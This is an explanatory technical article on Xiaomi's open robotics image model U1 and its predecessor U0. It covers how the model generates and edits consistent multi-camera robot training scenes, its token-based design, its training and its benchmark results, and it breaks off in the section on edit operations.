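# Xiaomi-Robotics-U1: an open model that generates and edits robot training scenes

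## What Xiaomi released and the problem it addresses

Xiaomi-Robotics-U1 (U1) is an image model for producing robot training data. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars, released it on December 2, 2026. The model has 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its pictures all show the view from a two-armed robot's cameras at a single moment, with one camera on its head and one on each wrist.

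U1 can generate the three views from only a written description of the scene and the robot state, meaning the positions and orientations of the robot's two hands and how far each gripper is open. It can also edit three existing camera images at once, following an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a different tablecloth. A single model performs both functions, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米发布Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026). The editing is meant to turn a few hours of recorded robot work into training data for many different rooms. In Xiaomi's tests, it raised a robot's average success rate in unfamiliar settings from 11.1% to 82.2%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026).

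Xiaomi published the model's weights (its trained parameters), the code for training and running it, and a technical report on the same day. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may use, change and resell the work, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence text and notices and mark the files they changed. A robotics firm could therefore download U1, adapt it to its own robot's cameras and sell the result without publishing its changes.

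Xiaomi's open-source release of U1 does not seem to include the training data. TechNode and 凤凰网科技 both list what Xiaomi made public, and neither list includes a dataset. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to run or adapt U1, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to retrain the model from scratch or check whether test scenes resemble those in the training set. Part of the data for U0, the predecessor that Xiaomi released in July, was private. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026) lists MiBot, a proprietary in-house collection of multi-camera robot recordings, alongside public datasets. Xiaomi also took longer to release U0's components. Its release log on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Xiaomi, 2026) lists weights and inference code in July and training code only in September.

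Xiaomi released U1 in December 2026, after three other robotics models that year. The first, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, came out in February. It is a policy, a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Open-Sources VLA Model Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes the policy controlling a two-armed robot as it folds towels and takes apart blocks. In July, Xiaomi released U0, a 38-billion-parameter generator of robot images and video, and a second policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1. TechNode reported that Xiaomi open-sourced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on August 5. In the U1 tests, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is the policy trained on U1's edited images.

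### Learning from demonstrations

In one of the five tasks in Xiaomi's tests, a two-armed robot at a table puts fruit into a bag. Writing rules for this by hand would be impractical because the fruit is in a different place each time and bags crumple. Instead, a person operates the robot to do the task over and over while a computer records.

In one common setup, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and holds a controller in each hand, and the robot's hands follow the controllers. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes such a system for a humanoid robot. The system records the operator's commands and the robot's readings of its own body position, and before each session it calibrates the offset between the operator's head and hands. Without this calibration, every recorded hand position could be off by the same few centimetres.

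One recorded run is a demonstration. Cut into moments, it gives for each moment *t* a set of camera images oₜ, a robot state sₜ and the action aₜ that the operator took, say "right hand two centimetres down, gripper half closed". The action serves as a label, the correct answer for those images and that state. Training a policy by imitation then becomes a prediction problem. In the simplest version, the computer adjusts the policy's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

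Σₜ ‖π(oₜ, sₜ, ℓ) − aₜ‖²

Here ℓ is the written instruction ("put the fruit in the bag") and π(oₜ, sₜ, ℓ) is the action the policy outputs. Most current policies predict a short stretch of movement instead of a single step and have more elaborate training objectives, but they are still trained to match the operator's recorded actions.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on a model that already handles images and text. According to 凤凰网科技's *小米具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1正式开源，基于超10万小时训练数据* (2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learns to take the current images and a description in language and predict a sequence of actions that would move the scene from its present state to the goal. In the fruit task, the robot carries out the predicted movement, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the fruit is in the bag.

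Researchers start from a vision-language model because it can already tell an apple from a stapler, which would take many robot recordings to teach. That knowledge about images is easy to lose, so Xiaomi's researchers trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on robot recordings and vision-language data together to preserve it (*Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, 2026).

Of the three cameras, the one on the head shows the table, the bag and both arms, but a hand closing on an apple blocks its view of the apple just when precision matters. A wrist camera moves with the hand and looks past the gripper's fingers from close up, so it shows the apple well but gives a poor view of everything else. *QuadArm-VLA* (2026) describes the same problem with a wrist camera on a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot's tasks ranged from the ground to a raised whiteboard, and its policy used a front camera on the body for context because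 the wrist camera's view moved with the hand.

### Why a new tablecloth can break a policy

Suppose an engineer uses three cameras to record one hour of fruit bagging at 30 frames a second. The recording captures 108,000 moments in 324,000 images, all showing the same table, white cloth and lamp.

The training objective doesn't specify which pixels matter. If only fruit ever lay on the white cloth in the recordings, "reach for the fruit" and "reach for whatever stands out against the white cloth" both give the right action at every recorded moment, so the sum above is the same for either rule. The rules differ only when something else, such as a phone charger, is left on the table. Lighting causes problems more directly, because a coloured lamp changes nearly every pixel value in all three images, and an apple under blue light may look less like the apples in the recordings than a plum did.

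Xiaomi showed a similar case. With a new tablecloth, coloured lights and clutter on the table, the robot trained only on the original demonstrations packed binder clips and a power bank into the bag along with the fruit, according to *小米发布具身领域新模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The robot also trained on edited images left the clutter alone and kept picking fruit. The "whatever stands out" rule would produce the first robot's behaviour, but the failure doesn't show which features its policy relied on. The coloured light alone might have made the fruit and power bank harder to tell apart.

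Small errors also tend to grow. If odd lighting makes the hand land two centimetres to the side, the next images show an apple slipping out of its grip. Skilled operators rarely record such slips, so the policy has few or no examples of how to recover from them.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation before the fruit task. Its technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, presents it as able to follow instructions in unseen environments straight away. It also learns new tasks from little data. Xiaomi's page for the model reports an overall success rate of 75% on four new tasks, including packing a phone and refilling a printer, after training on less than ten hours per task on average. π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, reached 40%.

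Yet this same policy started from 11.1% in the U1 tests. *小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (杨, 2026) reports that it had one to eight hours of real demonstrations for each task. A plausible explanation is that the last round of training, on a narrow set of recordings, ties the new skill to the room where people recorded it, whatever the policy learned earlier from other rooms. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* describes a related effect in image generators, where adapting a broadly trained model on robot data alone weakens its ability to generalise because the data are so repetitive. If policies behave the same way, more variety in the earlier training will have a limited effect, and the task's own demonstrations will need to be more varied too.

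### The price of recording every variation

The obvious remedy is to record the fruit task in more places, but this takes a lot of time. Ten tablecloths, five kinds of lighting and ten arrangements of clutter make 500 combinations. At an hour each, recording them all would take 500 hours of both an operator's and a robot's time. Not every combination is needed, but even a tenth of them would take 50 hours, and most of the work would have to be repeated for a different task, such as shelving books.

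Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*, a French article on the release, calls this cost one of the main obstacles in robotics. In July, 辛 (2026) made the same case for the predecessor in *小米开源Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, arguing that real recordings are expensive and slow to gather and can hardly cover every combination of light, background, objects and robot body.

Companies still gather them on a large scale. 雷峰网's *给机器人造一座「数据工厂」，小米 Robotics-U0 如何破解具身智能最难的一道题？* describes factory workers in India who wear head cameras while they assemble and sort, and Tesla staff who wear camera helmets and backpacks while they repeatedly pick up cups, wipe tables and draw curtains. Some data companies pay ordinary people to film themselves folding laundry. Xiaomi collected the 100,000 hours behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with UMI devices, which are handheld grippers that work without a robot present, but that many hours would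 still take one person fifty years at 2,000 working hours a year.

### What an edit has to leave alone

U1 edits the images in existing recordings. A recorded moment (o, s, a) becomes (o′, s, a), with new images but the same robot state and action. The hour recorded on the white cloth can then also serve as training data for scenes with a checked cloth, purple light or a nearby pile of stationery, without an operator having to record more.

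This works only if the recorded action is still correct for the edited images. If an edit moved the apple five centimetres to the left, the recorded action would send the gripper to the apple's old position, and the policy would learn to miss. If an edit added a mug in the arm's path, the policy would learn to drive the arm through mugs. Even drawing the gripper slightly too far open is a problem, because the images would contradict the recorded state that the policy also receives. For its training data, Xiaomi therefore changed tablecloths, lighting and clutter but kept the robot's pose and the shape and position of the objects it handles, as Goodtech and 快科技 both report. U1 can also move objects, but moving the apple would require new actions as well as new images.

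The other condition is multi-view consistency, which means the three images must show the same objects in the same places in the scene. 快科技 gives the example of an instruction to move a cardboard box forward by seven centimetres. All three views have to show the box in its new place, at the right size for each camera and with the right overlap with other objects. The correct change differs a good deal between views. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If the box moves directly away from a head camera one metre away, it should look about 6.5% smaller. If it moves the same distance directly away from a wrist camera only 20 centimetres away, it should look about 26% smaller. In the view from a side camera, the box should mostly slide across the frame.

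An ordinary image editor that handles each picture separately cannot keep such changes consistent across camera views. It might put a binder clip next to the apple in the head view but not in the wrist view, or paint stripes on the cloth in one image and checks in another. The policy would then train on contradictory images paired with an action that is still correct. It could reduce its error by relying less on one of the cameras, perhaps the one it needs for grasping.

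*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* makes a similar distinction, arguing that generated views must look realistic and also fit how the robot's arms can move and where its cameras sit. According to 辛, Xiaomi compared U0 with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.0 on 300 samples and found that the OpenAI model produced pictures that matched the text but was more likely than U0 to misplace objects between views or change the pose of an arm. A person might not notice these errors when looking at a single picture.

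All of this editing happens before training. According to 快科技, the robot runs only its policy, so the time a 34-billion-parameter model needs to generate three images lengthens data preparation but doesn't slow the robot's movements.

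## How one model handles text and camera images

U1 works like the language models behind chatbots, but it handles images as well as text. A language model splits text into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and predicts each token from the ones before it. To make an edit, U1 takes a written instruction and three camera images as one sequence of tokens, then continues it with the tokens of three new images. Models that produce their output piece by piece like this are called autoregressive, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Xiaomi uses a purely autoregressive framework for both generating and editing. Diffusion models, the other common kind of image generator, start from random noise and refine the whole picture over several rounds.

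U1's design comes from Emu3.5, an open model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) published in 2025. Goodtech names Emu3.5 as U1's starting point, and Xiaomi also built U0 on it. The sizes below come from BAAI's paper, *Emu3.5* (2025). U1 probably has the same sizes, because changing the vocabulary or layers would discard much of what Emu3.5 had learned.

### Turning pixels into tokens

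A separate network, the image tokenizer, converts each image into tokens that the language model can use. It first represents each patch of 16 by 16 pixels as a list of 256 numbers. It then finds the closest match in a codebook, a fixed table of 131,072 such lists that it learned from a varied collection of images. Only the position of that match goes into the sequence, as the patch's visual token. For instance, the token for a patch of white tablecloth might be 48,213. To turn the tokens back into an image, a decoder looks up their entries in the codebook and computes the pixels.

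The conversion loses detail. Each pixel has three colour values of eight bits, so a patch holds 6,144 bits, but a choice among 131,072 entries holds only 17, about 360 times fewer. Many slightly different patches therefore share an entry. *Emu3.5* describes an optional second decoder that doubles the resolution and improves fine detail, especially in text and faces.

For robot data, this means that every edit slightly changes the rest of the picture too. An autoregressive editor generates tokens for the whole new image, including the areas that should stay the same. Even if it picks the right token for every patch of an apple, the decoded apple will differ slightly from the recorded one. The difference should be harmless on an apple, but a blurred edge on an earphone case might matter to a policy that has to grip the case.

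### One vocabulary for words and patches

Emu3.5's text vocabulary has 151,854 entries and comes from Qwen, a family of language models by the Chinese company Alibaba. BAAI's researchers added the 131,072 codebook entries, so text and image tokens share one vocabulary of 282,926 entries. Each entry has a row of 5,120 numbers in an input table, which represents the token when it occurs in the sequence, and another row in an output table, which the network uses to compute how likely that token is to come next.

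The extra rows account for most of the difference between a 32-billion-parameter language model and a 34-billion-parameter image model. They add 131,072 × 5,120 × 2 parameters, or about 1.3 billion. Without them, Emu3.5 would have about 32.8 billion parameters instead of 34.1 billion. Most of the remaining parameters are in 64 transformer layers, which combine information from across the sequence and process text and image tokens alike.

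U0 handles all its tasks the same way, by turning everything into a single sequence. Earlier robot models of this kind often had a separate output module for each task, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*. Because U0's tasks share one format, the network can use what it learns about lamps from ordinary photographs when it generates the lighting on a robot's table.

### Predicting the next token

Xiaomi's researchers write the probability of an output in U0 as a product:

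P(Y | C) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ P(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, C)

C is the context, a sequence x₁, …, xₙ that can include text tokens, image tokens and tokens for controlling a robot. Y is the output, a sequence of T tokens y₁, …, y_T. y₍<ₜ₎ is all the output tokens before position t, and ∏ means that the factors are multiplied together. The probability of a set of camera images is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Any joint probability can be split up this way, so the formula itself contains no assumptions about images, and everything the model knows about them is in the network that estimates the factors.

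During training, the computer has the correct output. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the computer adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the correct token. The penalty is 1.39 if that probability is one in four and 4.61 if it is one in a hundred. Assigning equal probability to all the codebook entries would give a penalty of 11.78.

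The model generates a new image one token at a time, drawing each token from its own probabilities and adding it to the sequence. If the instruction asks for a checked tablecloth, the first patches of cloth set the colour and spacing of the checks, and later patches can match them because each token depends on all earlier tokens, y₍<ₜ₎. The three views can also agree with each other because tokens from one view are part of the context for tokens in another.

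The formula doesn't describe where the cameras sit or how perspective works, though, so the network has to learn both from examples. If it gets an early patch wrong, the mistake stays in the sequence and influences later patches.

### What three views cost

A 512 by 512 pixel image has 512 ÷ 16 = 32 patches in each direction, so it becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 visual tokens. *ScanAR* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counts 31 tokens that mark the ends of rows, which makes 1,055 sequential predictions per image. Three views need 3,072 visual tokens, and an edit doubles that total because its context also includes the three original images.

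| Size of each view | One view | Three views | Edit: three views in, three out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 pixels | 256 | 768 | 1,536 |
| 512 × 512 pixels | 1,024 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 4,096 | 12,288 | 24,576 |

The instruction adds perhaps 20 or 30 tokens. Emu3.5 can handle up to 32,768 tokens in a sequence, so an edit at the largest size in the table would use three quarters of that limit. U0's scenes are much smaller. According to Qu and colleagues, U0 puts all the views on one canvas of about a megapixel, or about 4,096 tokens. If three views share it equally, each has about as many pixels as a 590 by 590 image.

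Generating the new images takes most of the time, because the network produces them token by token but can process the original images all together. Editing all 108,000 moments from the hour of fruit bagging at 512 by 512 pixels would take about 332 million visual tokens for each new tablecloth. Xiaomi's ScanAR method reduces the generation time by producing most rows of an image in one step each.

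### From Qwen3-32B to U1

This line of models starts with Qwen3-32B, a text-only language model. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, BAAI built Emu3.5 on it. BAAI's researchers trained Emu3.5 on over 13 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. They used about 63 million videos averaging six and a half minutes each, roughly 790 years of footage in total. Software selected about one frame every four seconds, and speech recognition produced the transcripts.

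Video seems to be good preparation for a model that has to draw the same table as seen by three cameras. When someone films a kitchen while walking through it, successive frames show the same cups from changing angles, unlike a collection of unrelated photographs. After this stage, BAAI's researchers trained Emu3.5 on specific tasks, including image editing, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. They reported that it matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at generating and editing pictures.

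U0 and U1 both start from Emu3.5. On Goodtech's account, Xiaomi therefore built U1 directly from that model rather than by training U0 further. The article doesn't specify whether Xiaomi used the general Emu3.5 or Emu3.5-Image, a version for making images. Either way, U1 would have inherited none of U0's training on robot scenes, so Xiaomi had to repeat that training.

U1's main network is probably the same size as U0's, although the announced sizes are 34 billion parameters for U1 and 38 billion for U0. Xiaomi Robotics' *Unified Embodied Synthesis with World Foundation Models*, the project page for U0, gives 38 billion. U0's technical report gives 38 billion in the abstract but 34 billion in the section on making a smaller version. On Hugging Face, the July page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* listed 38 billion parameters, although the stored weights came to 34 billion. By September, Xiaomi had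 changed the description to 34 billion. The layer sizes that Qu and colleagues list for U0 are also identical to Emu3.5's.

The missing four billion parameters probably belong to U0's fast variant, Xiaomi-Robotics-U0-FlashAR. It has a prediction head, an extra output module that lets it generate several visual tokens at a time. An output table for the full vocabulary would account for only about 1.4 billion parameters, so the head would need several layers of its own to make up the rest. ScanAR, which speeds up U1, adds no parameters.

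### How Xiaomi trained U0

Xiaomi's researchers collected 9.5 million samples (56.4 billion tokens) for single-step tasks, such as generating images from a description, and 2.6 million video clips (49.6 billion tokens) for tasks that unfold over time. Together, that is less than 1% of the data Emu3.5 had already been trained on, so U0 had to learn about robots without much training to relearn anything else.

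Xiaomi's training data combined real and simulated robot recordings with driving scenes, footage from people walking around, video games and 3D scans of rooms. Each scan shows a room from many viewpoints with accurate geometry, which is useful for a model that has to keep several camera views consistent. Filters removed blurred and poor-quality images, and another check compared the gripper in the image with its recorded state.

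Most of the recordings came with only a rough label for the task, so Xiaomi used Qwen3-VL-235B, a large Alibaba model that takes in images and text, to write detailed descriptions. For robot scenes, it described five things separately: the workspace, the objects the task needs, the other objects, the lighting and the background. A user can then rewrite the lighting description without changing the other four. Errors in the captions also affect what Xiaomi's model learns. If Qwen3-VL mislabels plums as apples, Xiaomi's model learns to draw plums when asked for apples.

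In a recording of fruit bagging, the hand spends most of its time travelling and very little closing on an apple. So Xiaomi used a clustering program to find the points where the motion or grip changed, based on hand positions and gripper signals, and took training images from around those points. The researchers also gave extra weight to rare objects and to grasping, releasing and placing, and used fewer near-identical recordings.

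One such moment could be used for two exercises. In the first, U0 had to generate the camera images from the description. In the second, it was also given depth maps, which show how far away each part of the scene is, and had to fill in matching colours and materials. Software can estimate depth from an ordinary image, so neither exercise needed a person to prepare the answer.

U0 also trained on sequences. It learned to alternate between written steps of a task and pictures of the table after each step, and to continue videos at one, three or five frames a second. Xiaomi presents all this as a single framework but released separate sets of weights. The September page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* lists one model for scenes and edits and another, called Sequence, for steps and video.

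### What U0 kept of its general ability

As with Xiaomi-Robotics-0, training on robot data alone could have erased much of U0's broader knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To produce a tablecloth with sunflowers, for example, U0 relies on training pictures that robots didn't take. Xiaomi therefore kept training it on ordinary image generation and editing alongside the robot data.

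Xiaomi's researchers tested what U0 had retained using GenEval, which checks whether a generated picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. U0 scored 0.74 out of 1, against 0.87 for Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image. That gap alone is weak evidence of forgetting, since Qwen-Image is a different model. A better comparison is Emu3.5-Image, which scored 0.80 when Qu and colleagues tested it at 512 by 512 pixels.

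| GenEval category | Emu3.5-Image | U0 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Single object | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Colours | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Position | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

About half of the gap to Qwen-Image therefore existed before U0. Emu3.5-Image was already weak at counting, where the gap is largest. The drops of 13 points in position and 17 in matching colours to objects look more like real losses, although the two tests may have used different settings. Xiaomi's researchers conclude that U0 avoided catastrophic forgetting, which is fair for simple pictures. But U0 seems to have become worse at requests like "a red cup to the left of a green bowl", which are just the kind someone setting up a robot scene would make. Measuring how much the ordinary images helped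 would require comparing U0 with an otherwise identical model trained only on robot data.

U0 did better at editing, averaging 4.08 on ImgEdit, where a judge rates edits from 1 to 5. It nearly matched Qwen-Image at adjusting something already in the picture (4.15 against 4.16) and was somewhat behind at replacing objects (4.35 against 4.66). The widest gap was in the hybrid category (3.27 against 3.82).

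Xiaomi also made a version of U0 with about 4 billion parameters by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. Both models received the same correct sequences. For each visual token, the small model was trained to predict the right answer and to match the probabilities the large model gave to all the alternatives. Those probabilities add information because the recording contains only one answer, even when others would have fitted. If two shades of white cloth were both plausible, for example, the large model would give both a high probability. After 2,000 steps, Xiaomi removed the large model and continued training on the correct answers alone.

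The small model scored 0.68 on GenEval and 3.89 on ImgEdit, a modest loss for a network about one eighth the size of the large one. In robot videos, it fell behind mainly on physical behaviour and on following instructions precisely. Hugging Face lists its weights as 5 billion parameters. The shared vocabulary probably helps explain that count, because the small model keeps every entry, and two tables of 282,926 rows take up about 1.4 billion parameters even at half the large model's width. At two bytes per parameter, the small model's weights need about 10 gigabytes of memory and the large model's about 68, so only the small model would fit on an ordinary graphics card.

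### What had to change for U1

U1 needs different training examples from U0 because it takes different inputs. For robot edits, U0 takes depth maps and a full description of the new scene. If a user supplies colour images, a separate program converts them to depth maps, which discards the colours. U1 takes the colour images directly, with an instruction that only has to mention the change.

Examples of edits are harder to get than pairs of images and depth maps, which any recorded frame can provide. To learn "replace the white cloth with a checked one", a model needs three images with the white cloth and three with the checked cloth, with the arms in exactly the same pose in both sets. Ordinary recordings don't contain such pairs because operators never repeat a movement exactly. A simulator could render the same moment with two different cloths, or an existing image model could generate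 one half of the pair. Neither 凤凰网科技 nor Goodtech describes how Xiaomi obtained its examples or how many ordinary images it mixed in. The figures of 9.5 million samples and 2.6 million clips are for U0 and don't indicate how much data Xiaomi used for U1.

The later training stages also differ. U1 produces single moments, so it has no obvious need for U0's training on video. Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to improve U1's edits. Examples for generating scenes from scratch were probably easier to find. U0 learned that task from descriptions and images. U1 also needs the robot state, but demonstrations already record it alongside the camera images.

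## Generating a new scene from the robot's state

U1's other function generates the three cameras' first images from a written description and the robot state. An engineer can use it to get pictures of a robot bagging fruit in a hospital kitchen, for example, without having a recording from such a kitchen to edit.

The state is a list of at least 14 numbers: for each hand, three for the position, at least three for the orientation and one for the gripper opening. The description covers the rest, for example "a steel counter under white ceiling lights, with three apples and an open paper bag". With s for the state and d for the description, U1 has to estimate

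P(o_head, o_left, o_right | s, d)

and it does so token by token, as it does for edits.

### Why the pose of the hand matters

A head camera shows roughly the same stretch of table wherever the hands are. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so the hand's pose determines the camera's:

C = H · M

H is the position and orientation of the hand, which the robot state contains. M is the fixed offset between the hand and the camera mounted on it, and C is the resulting position and orientation of the camera. All three are matrices, and multiplying them applies one shift and rotation after another. A point p on the table has coordinates C⁻¹p relative to the camera. Once H is known, the wrist image depends only on what the scene contains.

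U1's network has to learn this product from recordings that pair images with states, because nothing in its basic design calculates it. That includes learning M, which isn't among the inputs that 凤凰网科技 lists. If another robot's wrist cameras sit two centimetres further forward, the same state should produce different images, so a company with that robot would probably have to train U1 further on its own recordings.

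The state doesn't fully determine the position of the arms. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow while its hand stays still, so two different head images can both be correct for the same state.

### Raising the left hand

Suppose the left wrist camera has a 60-degree field of view and looks straight down at an apple 20 centimetres away. The left hand then rises 10 centimetres, while everything on the table stays where it is.

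In the left-wrist view, the apple should shrink to two thirds of its previous width, because it is now 30 centimetres away. The visible strip of table grows from about 23 to 35 centimetres across, so a paper bag 15 centimetres to the side of the apple comes into view. The gripper's fingers must keep their size and place in the image because they rise with the camera. If they shrank along with the apple, the image would wrongly show the gripper farther from its camera, even though it might look natural.

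In the head view, the left gripper and forearm should be higher, with the elbow bent differently and the arm's shadow in a new place. The apple and the bag stay where they are, although the hand may now hide a different part of them. The right-wrist camera hasn't moved, so nothing in its view changes except the left hand, if it is in the frame.

Tilting the hand affects the two views more unequally than raising it does. A 20-degree tilt of the left hand changes the head view only a little, but moves the apple almost two thirds of the way from the centre of the left-wrist image to its edge. Similarly, a one-centimetre change in the gripper opening is obvious in the wrist view but may be only a few pixels in the head view. A model could therefore get the head image nearly right and still produce a wrist image that doesn't match the given state.

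Two runs of U1 with different states would not give such a clean comparison. The description doesn't give the apple's exact position, and U1 samples its tokens at random, so the second run could put the apple somewhere else. The three images from one run must still match each other and the robot's state.

### U0's version and its test

U0 did not use the robot's state. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, each prompt named a type of robot arm and described the scene, so U0 could place the hands anywhere plausible as long as the views agreed with each other. The resulting scenes lacked the state, which is one of the policy's inputs. Scenes from U1 come with a state, but it matches the image only if U1 draws the hands in the positions the state specifies.

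To test U0, Xiaomi's researchers used 400 prompts written by a language model. Half were easy and described ordinary indoor scenes, and half were hard, with no restriction on the setting. U0 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.0 each generated a set of views for every prompt. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the OpenAI model reference images of the robot arm from several viewpoints. Annotators saw both sets side by side, in random order, and chose the better one, considering whether the views showed a single consistent layout and whether the scene matched the prompt.

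Xiaomi Robotics reports that the annotators preferred U0's images for 62.0% of the easy prompts and 68.5% of the hard ones. If each prompt received one verdict, that is 124 and 137 out of 200 each. Either result would be unlikely if the two models were equally good, but chance could easily explain the difference between easy and hard. The hard prompts go furthest beyond what robots usually record, so I would have expected them to favour GPT-Image-2.0 instead of U0.

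Xiaomi's researchers attribute U0's lead mainly to consistency between the views and rate the two models as comparable at following the prompt. The win rates can't confirm this because they reflect a single overall choice based on both criteria. The researchers used human judges because they think no automatic measure reliably detects whether several images show the same three-dimensional scene.

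A tester could partly check U1's generated scenes against the robot state. They could give U1 the state from a recorded moment and a description, estimate the grippers' pose in the generated images, and measure how far it differs from the input in centimetres and degrees. The U1 results that 凤凰网科技 and Goodtech report include no such measurement. The image test covers five types of edit, and the robot trials used edited recordings. U0's win rates are a poor substitute because U0 had no pose to match.

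Xiaomi also showed scenes from U0 for four types of robot arm. For one of them, the AGIBOT G2 from the Chinese company AgiBot, the training data came entirely from simulation, yet U0's images of it looked like photographs. The researchers attribute this to what the model had already learned about how the real world looks. This could help a company that has a simulator model of a new robot but no recordings. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and looking realistic doesn't prove that the arm's proportions or the camera positions match a real G2. Comparing the pictures with images from a real G2's cameras would settle that.

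### A picture without an action

U1 generates images for a given robot state, but nobody has moved the arm in the generated hospital kitchen, so there is no action label for the policy to imitate.

Borrowing the action from a recording with the same state doesn't work, because the objects in the generated scene may be in different places. For example, the operator may have moved left towards an apple 12 centimetres from the gripper, while U1, given only the words "three apples", may have drawn the nearest one on the right. A longer description would help a little, but phrases like "just left of the gripper" are too imprecise for a grasp that has to be accurate to about a centimetre. If U1 generated a separate scene for every moment of a recording, the apples could also jump about from one moment to the next. Edits avoid both problems when they keep the apple where the original images show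 it.

The generated images still have some uses besides teaching a policy how to move. An engineer could show them to a trained policy and see whether it reaches for an apple or a power bank, although someone would have to judge each result. The images could also be paired with their descriptions and used as general vision-language data. Xiaomi mixed data of this kind into the training of Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

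### Extending the first image into video

With U0, Xiaomi tried to generate video of a whole movement from a first image. Xiaomi trained the model on clips of 15 to 25 frames, with a task instruction and the first frame as context. Where a recording included actions, the researchers added silhouettes of the robot at later moments, rendered from the actions and a URDF, a file that describes a robot's parts and joints. The silhouettes show the robot's movement, so U0 has to generate only the robot's appearance and the effect on the scene. When it has just the instruction and first frame, it also has to generate the movement.

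Xiaomi entered U0 in WorldArena, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, Peking University and other institutions. Each test supplies a first frame, an instruction and the robot's actions. The benchmark rates the resulting video on 15 measures, and the overall score is their plain average. U0 scored 73.64, which put it first among 126 models on July 15, 2026, according to 辛. The second-place model scored 73.06 and the tenth 71.64, though the models differed more on individual measures.

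| WorldArena measure | U0 | Best of the other nine in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 93.86 | 92.62 |
| Interaction quality | 87.30 | 81.04 |
| Perspectivity (viewpoint geometry) | 98.84 | 97.58 |
| Depth accuracy | 85.25 | 94.99 |
| Trajectory accuracy | 41.89 | 51.41 |

U0 led the top ten on the first three measures but came seventh on depth accuracy and eighth on trajectory accuracy. Trajectory accuracy is probably the most important of the five for producing training data, because if the arm in the video strays from the intended path, the images no longer match the actions.

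The WorldArena score also provides little evidence about the missing actions, because the benchmark supplies them. Someone who already had the right actions for a new scene would not need to recover any labels. The relevant test starts from a generated first image and an instruction, and for this Xiaomi offers example videos. In one, the arm grasps a cup, lifts it and puts it down. In another, a sheet of paper bends as the arm picks it up and lags slightly behind when the arm moves sideways. U0 can continue several camera views at once, so a user could in principle start it from U1's three images.

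The video would still need action labels. A program could estimate the pose of both hands and the gripper openings in every frame and treat the change between frames as the action. Alternatively, a network trained on real recordings could predict the action from successive generated images. U1's known starting state would help, but small errors add up. If each estimated movement were off by two millimetres in the same direction, the hand would be almost five centimetres out after 25 frames.

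This is harder because U0's training videos had at most five frames a second, so a gripper could close between two frames, leaving the exact time unknown. U0 is also limited to 32,768 tokens. Three views of 256 by 256 pixels take 768 tokens, which leaves room for about 42 moments, or eight seconds at five frames a second, and silhouettes would use some of that room. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* names the token limit as an obstacle to longer videos and adds that errors accumulate because the model generates the scene and the video separately.

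Even perfectly recovered actions can be wrong if the video is physically impossible. Suppose an apple rises with a gripper that never quite touched it. The program would recover a smooth movement and label it a successful grasp, and the policy would learn to close its gripper beside apples. Running the actions on a real robot would expose the mistake, but someone would have to build the scene and run the robot for each attempt, which is the work that generated data is supposed to avoid.

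## Editing recorded scenes by instruction

U1's editing function starts from a recording, so the actions already exist. With o for the three recorded images, o′ for the three new ones and e for a sentence such as "replace the white tablecloth with a checked one", U1 has to estimate

P(o′_head, o′_left, o′_right | o_head, o_left, o_right, e)

凤凰网科技 does not list the robot state among the inputs for editing. U1 therefore has to infer the pose of the arms from the images alone, and nothing in the input constrains the new images to match the recorded robot state.

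### The five operations

Xiaomi lists five operations: transfer, replace, add, remove and move.

Transfer changes the look of a scene but not its shapes, following an instruction such as "light the table with a purple lamp from the left". Goodtech shows a robot at a sweeping task, with the room lighting changed in all three views. Such an edit changes almost every pixel but should leave every outline in place. The light must also come from the same place in every view. If the left wrist camera is rotated a quarter turn from the head camera, an apple lit on its left side in the head image should be lit at the top or bottom in the wrist image.

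Replace swaps one object for another, as in "replace the stapler with a mug". Each view that showed the stapler has to show the same mug from its own angle. If the handle points towards the head camera, the body of the mug should hide it from a camera on the far side. A mug is taller than a stapler, so it may hide part of the bag in one view but not another.

For an add instruction, such as "put a power bank behind the bag", U1 has to choose where the object goes and work out which cameras can see it. The head camera might show half of the power bank, the right wrist camera only a corner, and the left wrist camera none of it, in which case the left wrist image should stay unchanged. Adding the power bank to that image anyway would make the three views inconsistent.

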